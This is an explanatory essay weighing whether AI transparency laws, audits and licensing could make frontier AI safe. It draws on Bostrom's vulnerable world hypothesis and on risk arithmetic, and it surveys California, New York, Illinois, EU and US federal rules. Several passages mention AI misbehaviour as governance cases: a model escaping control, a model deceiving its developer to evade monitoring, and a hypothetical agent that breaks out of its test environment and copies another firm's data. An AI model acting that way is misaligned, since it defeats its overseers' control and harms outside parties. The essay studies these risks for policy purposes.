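# Would transparency, governance and licensing rules be enough to make AI development safe in the long run?

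## The semi-anarchic condition and what leaving it would require

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with everyday harms such as fraud or discrimination. A smaller part concerns the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, and the possibility that their systems could cause or enable a catastrophe on the scale of a world war or worse. For that part, governments and companies have adopted or proposed a fairly stable set of measures:

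- A transparency duty is a legal requirement to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents.
- A safety framework is a developer's own published plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and for responding to what it finds.
- An incident report is an account, usually to an authority, of a serious failure or misuse of a system.
- An audit is an outside party's examination of whether a developer does what it has promised or what the law demands.
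- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.
- An oversight body is a public authority with powers to demand information, to inspect and to impose penalties.
- A licence is an authority's prior permission, without which a developer may not train or release a system.
- A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies.
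- Verification is an outside party's check that companies or states are keeping a rule or an agreement.

A policy package combines several of these measures so that each makes up for some weakness in the others. Whether a package is enough depends on the standard it has to meet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets a demanding one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper about dangerous technology in general that mentions AI only in passing.

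### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, most of the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck rather than to particularly careful or wise technology policy.

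His main illustration is nuclear fission. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He considers what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Even if governments had banned nuclear research, the discovery would have leaked or scientists abroad would have repeated it, and no government could have collected all the glass.

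The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless by then it has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features.

1. Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even with an act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
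2. Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The world is partly anarchic, both between states and within them. Rival states have no authority above them that can settle their gravest disputes, and even a well-run state fails to prevent every murder. Societies can tolerate that second failure today only because a single murderer can do so little damage.

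Bostrom defines devastation as a destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because his concern is what would justify drastic changes in how states govern. A person who distrusts surveillance might still accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of an entire region.

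### Four types of vulnerability

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Bostrom instead classifies dangers by who would hold the destructive power and why they would use it. His own AI examples all belong to Type-2a, in which powerful actors have reasons to do great harm. They are a race to superintelligence, AI as a military technology that rewards whoever strikes first, and an AI police force that would let rulers kill much of their own population without fear of revolt. The pairings of AI dangers with the other three types are an interpretation.

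In a Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes"), destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. The more destructive a weapon is, the less easy it has to be to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, the great majority of cities might well survive. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. AI misuse resembles this type, assuming a capable model could give ordinary people the skills of weapons specialists. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* comes close to making this connection in a scenario where asymmetric weapons (weapons that let the weak do great harm to the strong) spread until the world is permanently vulnerable.

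Type-2a ("safe first strike") concerns a few powerful actors who have strong reasons to use destructive power. Many nuclear strategists think the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, once both superpowers had forces that could survive a first attack, notably submarines. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes those submarines easy to track. Whichever side struck first would then escape relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could be enough to start a war. He thinks a race to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) would be a real case of this type, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to states in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive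 military advantage, the United States has a motive to race for it, but the same assumption implies that racing raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the systems.

In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), no single actor can do the damage alone. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the roughly 3 now expected. Each driver and factory would still add only a trace of the carbon dioxide and would still have a reason to carry on. Cumulative harm from AI most resembles this type of vulnerability. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a "perfect storm" in which a split world economy, unstable automated markets and routine breaches of privacy worsen one another until they amount to an existential crisis. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did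 it happen?* (2026) likewise includes a "hot mess", a bad outcome with many contributing causes and no decisive event. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a researcher who helped to develop that idea doubts that good AI advisers would solve the problem, because even AI representatives that faithfully serve their owners may fail to solve collective action problems. The researcher is unsure, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once.

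In a Type-0 case ("surprising strangelets"), the risk is hidden. The name refers to the idea that a physics experiment might convert the planet into strange matter. Physicists put the chance at practically nil, but Bostrom worries that such an analysis could contain a mistake. He cites the Castle Bravo bomb, which American scientists in 1954 expected to yield 6 megatons, give or take 2. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that only one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction.

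Unforeseen loss of control over an AI system resembles a Type-0 vulnerability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which a capable system has, or could obtain, the resources and permissions it would need to escape control. Misalignment (aims that differ from those its makers intended) or malfunction could then trigger the loss of control. The playbook predicts that most pathways from such a state end this way, but acknowledges that this is speculative. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes a leading argument for concern, which holds that artificial agents will seek power. That argument depends on a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, and Thorstad finds that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in that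 form. If so, there is less reason to expect misaligned systems to seek power, but the concern about malfunction is largely unaffected.

How to classify a loss of control depends on why the developers went ahead. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases of bad luck, in which the key actors would have proceeded even if they had been well coordinated, because they misjudged the danger. A developer who knows the risk and proceeds because a rival would otherwise get there first belongs under Type-2a. Better testing may correct a misjudgement, but it does not remove the pressure of a race. Warnings about loss of control are now public and frequent, so a good part of the danger probably comes from that pressure.

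### What partial measures can and cannot do

Bostrom first considers two broad remedies. Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which he would count as an existential catastrophe in itself. A more modest remedy is differential technological development, which slows dangerous lines of work and speeds up protective ones. He recommends it as a way to gain time, but it is not a lasting solution where protection remains much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

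The other broad remedy is to change what people want. This has some promise for Type-2a, because there are few actors and a shift in the attitudes of two or three governments could matter a great deal, but it has little for Type-2b. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of perhaps less than 1 per cent of annual income would tempt half the world's population into a slightly harmful act. Doubling people's resistance to temptation would then avert disaster only if the gain was between 1 and 2 per cent.

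The outlook is worse still for Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual might plausibly reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. A technology that lets one person kill a million people may be roughly as likely as one that lets a person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. With a world population of about 8 billion, devastation in Bostrom's sense means 1.2 billion deaths. That would take 1,200 attackers with the weakest of these weapons, 12 with the middle one and one with the strongest. Halving the residual averts devastation only if the required number falls between the residual's new size and its old one.

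Bostrom gives the assumption and the result, and a reconstruction of the steps between them shows how narrow that window is. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, so take 8,000 people. If every order of magnitude for the required number of attackers is equally likely, starting from one, the risk is proportional to the logarithm of the residual:

- log 8,000 ≈ 3.90
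- log 4,000 ≈ 3.60

The reduction is a little under 8 per cent. To halve the risk, the residual would have to shrink to its square root, about 90 people worldwide.

Influencing or screening people works better in the early years of a technology, when only a few specialists can use it. Bostrom gives the example of vetting staff in certain biology laboratories. The same could be true of AI as long as a handful of companies control the most capable systems. It would stop being true of any system released as an open-weight model, because the trained parameters would be public and anyone could run or change it.

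He then goes through five countermeasures. Restricting information is the least dependable, and he calls censorship a stopgap at best. A scientist who explains why a discovery must stay secret has already revealed part of it, and even a perfectly kept secret does not prevent another laboratory from making the same discovery.

Restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure works well when the ingredients are scarce, but fails when they are as common as glass and batteries. Licensing is one such restriction, and Bostrom gives it as an example of partial protection, against a limited set of black balls. Licence requirements could discourage amateur biohacking, and a few closely monitored firms could sell DNA synthesis as a service so that nobody else would need to own the machine. Licences and compute thresholds for AI apply the same principle to training runs. They depend on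 dangerous capabilities continuing to require large quantities of specialised chips, and would become less effective if better methods needed far fewer.

Deterrence fails against the people who matter most for Type-1 vulnerabilities, the residual who would act even if the police caught every perpetrator. If the technology is destructive enough, arresting them afterwards doesn't help. Companies, by contrast, mind fines and lost business, so penalties may work much better on a developer than on a terrorist.

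Caution and risk assessment deserve the most attention, because safety frameworks, safety cases, audits and incident reports are mainly of this kind. Bostrom rates this strategy as weak and limited. One developer's restraint may not help much against a race, and it does almost nothing about lone attackers or harm that builds up from many small acts. It can help with a hidden risk, but only if less careful developers do not go ahead with the same technology. Assessment also lowers risk only when it leads to some other countermeasure. A test that reveals a dangerous capability protects nobody until someone secures, withholds or forbids the model, and publishing the result can show attackers what is possible.

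Bostrom thinks that, of the five, only surveillance combined with the means to stop an attack under way points towards a general solution. But it covers only the acts that a state wants to prevent. A government that could perfectly enforce any climate rule at home would still have to persuade other governments to adopt it. In the "safe first strike" case, the states themselves are the danger, so tighter control at home may not help keep the peace, or may make war easier to wage.

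### The two governance gaps

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to withstand black balls would require closing two gaps. Within states, governments would need enough preventive policing to stop any individual or small group, even one that no punishment deters, from carrying out a highly illegal act, and to do so with extremely high reliability. Between states, governments would need a way to solve the gravest global problems and to cooperate where vital security interests are at stake, even when they have strong incentives to cheat on agreements or refuse to sign them.

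Some dangers would require both preventive policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to police its citizens closely enough would endanger all the others. To show what very strong policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that streams video and sound to software that checks for suspicious acts. He estimates that it would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

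He argues that waiting until the danger is obvious is risky. Several decades of negotiation have produced only limited nuclear disarmament, although all sides accepted that the threat was real. States did phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But a new vulnerability might leave only hours or days to respond, so an institution that takes years to build would have to exist already, perhaps on standby.

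Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He sets aside most of the drawbacks of closing the gaps, such as the help that mass surveillance would give to despots, so he gives one reason to create stronger powers but does not judge whether they should be created overall. He suggests that it may be prudent to begin with partial fixes in the fields where black balls seem most likely, though these would cover only some scenarios and might not last.

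A package of measures for AI could succeed without meeting Bostrom's general standard. He writes of stabilizing the world with respect to a particular vulnerability, and in principle states could close both gaps in the semi-anarchic condition for AI alone. They would have to be able to stop anyone from building or using an AI system capable of devastation, and to keep an agreement among all the countries that could build one. This would take less than universal surveillance or a world government, but how much less depends on how cheap such systems become and how widely they spread.

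### Existential security and the arithmetic of risk

While the governance gaps concern what states can do, a second standard concerns how much risk remains. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, holds that AI governance should aim at existential security, a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible and stays so forever, or at least until humanity has had time to plan its future carefully. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia from which it never recovers. The threshold for an existential catastrophe is higher than Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would count as devastation, but not as an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

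Convergence Analysis argues that any non-negligible existential risk, given enough time, makes catastrophe all but certain. This is its reply to the obvious objection that risk management never ends and never reduces risk to zero. If the annual risk is a constant *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is still nearly 10 per cent. The Stern Review of 2007 on climate change used the lower rate as a modelling assumption for the annual risk of extinction, according to *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* Neither rate is an estimate of the danger from AI.

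The result changes if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it is 1 per cent a year for the first decade and halves each decade after that. Over an unlimited time, the annual risks sum to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 percentage points, which gives a total chance of about 18 per cent after compounding.

| Path of the risk | Chance of catastrophe in the first century | Chance over all time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, constant | 63% | approaches 100% |
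| 0.1% a year, constant | about 10% | approaches 100% |
| 1% a year, halving every decade | about 18% | about 18% |
| 1% a century, falling by a tenth each century | 1% | just under 10% |

The last row is an example from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes. Ord describes existential security as a place where risk "is low and stays low". He thinks continual risk management can be enough, as long as the risk tends to fall over time. If the risk stayed constant, it would have to be tiny. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1 per cent.

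The starting level of risk matters as well as how fast it falls. On the path that halves every decade, more than half of the total risk (9.6 percentage points) falls in the first ten years. If the same path had begun at 0.1 per cent a year, the total would be about 2 per cent.

Convergence Analysis also gives a rougher benchmark, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year would meet it, because the expected time to failure would be a thousand years, but the chance of failure in each century would still be nearly one in ten. A falling risk is therefore the better criterion.

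Convergence Analysis uses the term "theory of victory" for a secure end state, which it calls an endgame, together with a plausible strategy people can act on to reach it. The end state should keep humanity's options open, and the strategy should hold up across a range of possible futures. A plan for every major company to stop voluntarily and at once is not plausible, and hoping for a technical barrier gives people nothing to act on. Nuclear deterrence also fails the criteria because, although no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, it works only as long as nuclear powers behave rationally enough.

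Convergence Analysis discusses three candidates without choosing between them. One is an indefinite international moratorium on AI beyond a certain threshold. Another is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or AI-enhanced agency with the power to enforce security. The third is defensive acceleration, in which the defensive uses of AI stay permanently ahead of the offensive ones. A package of transparency duties, audits and licences is not one of the three, but it might still lead towards one of them, because Convergence Analysis favours measures that support several candidates at once and gives stronger governance organisations as an example.

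A package of measures for AI therefore has to do three things. It must stop determined individuals, including those whom no penalty deters. It must bind rival states when they would gain by breaking the rules. And it must keep lowering the risk, rather than hold it at a level that only looks small in any one year.

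## What the current laws and licensing proposals require

Most of the laws that now govern frontier AI require developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk, follow them and report serious failures. The company still decides whether to train or release a model. The European Union goes further, because its regulator can order a model off the European market. A licence would go further still, because it would apply before training began.

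### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, and two other states have since passed laws closely modelled on it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later rounds of training. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Most duties apply to large developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at 100 million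 dollars and required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers dropped both provisions to address opponents' concerns.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

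- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law's threshold of fifty casualties is far below the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation, so the law also covers harms much too small to threaten civilization. But it covers only harm from a "single incident", which excludes harm that builds up from many small acts, and it separately exempts lawful activity of the federal government.

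SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the law). It must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or define adequate safeguards, but it requires the company to follow its own framework. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

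By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law forbids materially false statements about any of this, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

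Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights (the trained parameters) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

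Employees are a second source of information. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

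Only the Attorney General can sue for breaches of the transparency duties, and a court can impose a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. The law does not authorize anyone to delay a training run, block a release or withdraw a model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million for a first violation, and from 30 million to 3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. California, New York and Illinois now use the same thresholds and definition of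 catastrophic risk, and their laws differ mainly in timing and enforcement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main start dates | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for filings, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
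| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a standing office, funded by the large developers, that can write further rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. This law is easier to strengthen than California's because California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature has to act on them.

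The RAISE Act also contains a clause that resembles a licence. From 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but the act doesn't require it to include evidence of safety. The act also gives the office no grounds for rejecting a correctly completed statement. The penalty for failing to file is 1,000 dollars a day. Illinois has the same requirement and daily penalty.

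The main new requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is that, from 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier safety, and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must show the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

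Under the Illinois act, the auditor checks whether the company has published what the law requires and followed its own framework. The auditor's report must also assess the company's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a company that follows a lax framework could pass.

California's SB 53 and Illinois's frontier AI safety law both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, in almost identical words, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) credits Illinois with going beyond California on this point. California gives employees more in one respect, because its law lets covered employees bring their own lawsuits over retaliation and recover their legal fees, as Wilson Sonsini points out.

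According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of those states, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. The federal government could easily displace these laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and all three allow companies to meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois accepts federal rules as a substitute only if they also require independent audits.

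### Voluntary verification in California

In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills meant to build a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme, starting on 1 January 2027, in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems under rules overseen by the state's Government Operations Agency. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it will require these organisations to have appropriate expertise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called them "super-auditors" because they would judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum, which the Illinois audit does not assess. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards of independence, transparency and integrity.

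SB 813 does not require any frontier developer to submit to an assessment, and the companies most likely to volunteer are probably those that expect to do well. The bill may be more valuable later, if the state or another government makes audits compulsory and competent auditors already exist. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

### The European Union's AI Act

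The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Each company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can show that they comply by following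 a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

The duty to mitigate makes the act stricter than SB 53. Under SB 53 a developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, while under the act a regulator can also find that the framework was too weak. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model, and the Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw or recall it. Fines run up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. These powers are so new that it is not yet clear how readily the Commission will use them against a major company.

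### Federal measures in the United States

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on government review of frontier models. It sets a 30-day review period, down from 90 days in a May draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months ago*. The cut followed industry pushback. PPC Land describes the rationale as giving the government visibility into powerful models before their public release, which is much less than a right to refuse them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

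President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord calls for an auditor fifteen months before Illinois will require one, but it is voluntary. No court can enforce it, and a company that signed it can leave without paying a fine.

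### How a licence would work

Under all these rules, a company that hears nothing from the authorities may go ahead. Under a licensing system, it would have to wait for approval. One of the more detailed licensing proposals comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, last revised in 2025) argues for preventing the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence) and superintelligence, and building other kinds of AI instead. His proposed tiers of regulation would cover all AI short of AGI and superintelligence.

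Under the scheme in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a system's tier depends mainly on how many of three properties it has: strong autonomy, strong generality and strong intelligence. A system with strong autonomy can take many steps or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight. One with strong generality can do a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody specifically trained it for. One with strong intelligence matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must do so across a broad range of tasks.

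| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus technical requirements |
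| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

GPT-4, released in 2023, counts as general but not autonomous or expert, which puts it in RT-1. Self-driving cars are autonomous and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert, but neither is general. Today's leading models can do long technical tasks with little supervision, so most of them would probably fall into RT-3 or above. The Future of Life Institute argues that this arrangement spares narrow, low-risk systems from heavy requirements and gives companies a reason to innovate in order to meet the standards.

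For an RT-2 system, the developer must submit a safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays below a level the authorities have set. Independent auditors then attack the system both from outside and with full access to its internal workings, and the national authority in each country where people could use the model must approve the result. For an RT-3 system, a national authority must approve the safety and security plan before training, then approve the finished model based on a safety case that guarantees bounded risk. The model must also meet requirements for cybersecurity, controllability, alignment with human values and resistance to malicious use, and it must have a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. If the developer can't show these things, the model is not approved, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

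The scheme does not specify how much risk the authorities should accept, and a good deal depends on this. If they accepted a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe for each system, and approved ten systems a year with independent risks, the combined risk would be about 1 per cent a year. That would be far too high for existential security if it stayed constant. Licensing reliably lowers the total risk only if the standard tightens as the number of systems grows.

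RT-4 is a ban with no safety case, and it stays in place until an international agreement lifts the cap. A system running at the maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the training limit of 10²⁷ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Keep the Future Human also counts training computation more broadly than the state laws do. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses it to generate training data for a smaller model trained with 5 × 10²⁵. SB 53 counts a model's original training and later modifications to it, so the smaller model would probably fall below its threshold. Aguirre would add the computation used to train the larger model, for a total of at least 5.5 × 10²⁶.

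The scheme relies on the chips themselves to enforce the cap. In Aguirre's example for the United States, the government would first ask companies to stop all training runs above the cap, and within about a year it would require them to register runs above 10²⁵ operations. Large clusters of specialised chips would stop unless they regularly got permission to continue from a remote "governor", which would receive data about what the hardware is doing. An international agency would later take over part of this oversight.

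Liability law would also make developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems pay for any harm their models caused, even without proof of negligence, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A developer with an approved safety case could return to ordinary liability rules, so companies would have a financial reason to seek approval even where the licence did not require it.

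### Whether any country requires a licence

No jurisdiction appears to require a licence of this kind for training a frontier model. The New York and Illinois filings come closest in wording, but they are registrations. A 2023 federal executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations but not to obtain a licence for them.

China comes closest to requiring a licence, though for release rather than training. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials test a service before they accept the filing, so the procedure works much like a licence to release. It is largely a form of content control. The measures do not apply to companies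 that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a model of any size without this approval.

### One model's path through the rules

A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue starts training a new model in Texas in early 2028, when all the state laws fully apply. It plans to use 5 × 10²⁶ operations and to sell the model in all three states and the EU.

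**Training.** The company needs a published framework and current filings in New York and Illinois, which it will already have from its earlier models. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10²⁵ operations. Nobody has to approve the run, and none of these rules lets anyone halt it. The EU's act does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. Under Aguirre's scheme, the model would be in RT-3, so the run could not begin until an authority had accepted the company's plan. The scheme would make a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations illegal.

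Once the model works, the company's engineers use it to write code for its successor. The company sends the three state authorities a summary of its risk assessment for this internal use, by default once a quarter. The authorities can pass on concerns, but they have no power to make the company stop.

Suppose the company's own tests now show that the model can give expert-level help with a pathogen. Its framework says it will not release such a model without strong safeguards, and the safeguards are not ready. If the company keeps to the framework, the rules have worked. But if a rival is about to release something similar, the company might rewrite the framework and publish its reasons, or simply break its promise. Breaking it would risk a penalty of up to 1 million dollars in California, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes, and up to 600 million dollars in the EU. If the company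 decided purely on cost, the EU fine could deter it, but the California penalty would give it little reason to comply.

**Release.** The federal government has its 30-day review period, if the executive order is still in force. The company publishes its transparency report on launch day. From this point the European Commission can evaluate the model and, if it finds a serious risk, have it restricted or withdrawn in Europe. The American state authorities can only seek penalties in court. Under Aguirre's scheme, the company couldn't release the model until its safety case had been approved in each country.

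After customers have been using the model for months, the auditor that Illinois requires finds that the company departed from its framework. The finding becomes public within 30 days and could embarrass the company or support a lawsuit.

Suppose an agent based on the model breaks out of the company's test environment, enters another firm's servers and copies data, but nobody is hurt. The state laws would not require the company to report this as a loss of control, because that category requires death or bodily injury. The company would have to report it if the agent had deceived the company to get past its monitoring and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deadline would be 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. The EU would require a report if the break-in did serious harm to property or critical infrastructure. The European Commission could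 then order the model off the European market, but that order would not stop its use in the United States. If the company had published the weights, a recall would not reach the copies that people had already downloaded.

Under the existing package of rules, once training has begun, only one public authority has an express power to remove the model, and only from its own market. Other laws might give a court or a president further grounds to act in an emergency, but companies could not predict when that would happen and authorities could not count on it.

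The table below gives a judgement of what each measure could do about each of the three features of the semi-anarchic condition if everyone it covers complied.

| Measure | Limited preventive policing | Limited global governance | Widely differing motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Informs the state; gives it no power to stop a model | Reaches foreign companies that serve California; binds no government | Small fines and bad publicity; some protection for staff who speak up |
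| RAISE Act | Brings faster reports; gives no power to stop a model | Same reach through New York | Higher fines for repeat violations |
| SB 315 | Adds a yearly check on companies' promises | Same reach through Illinois | Makes broken promises easier to expose |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | May supply skilled auditors for later laws | No effect | Rewards careful companies; careless ones can stay out |
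| EU AI Act | Can remove a model from the market, usually after release | Binds 27 countries to one set of rules | Fines large enough to change a company's calculations |
| White House Accord | No new legal power | Covers six American companies | Depends on the signatories' goodwill |
| Aguirre's licensing (proposed) | Can stop training and release wherever authorities control the chips | Needs an international agency to bind rivals | Works whatever a developer's motives, unless it can train unnoticed |

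## The case that small steps can build up to enough

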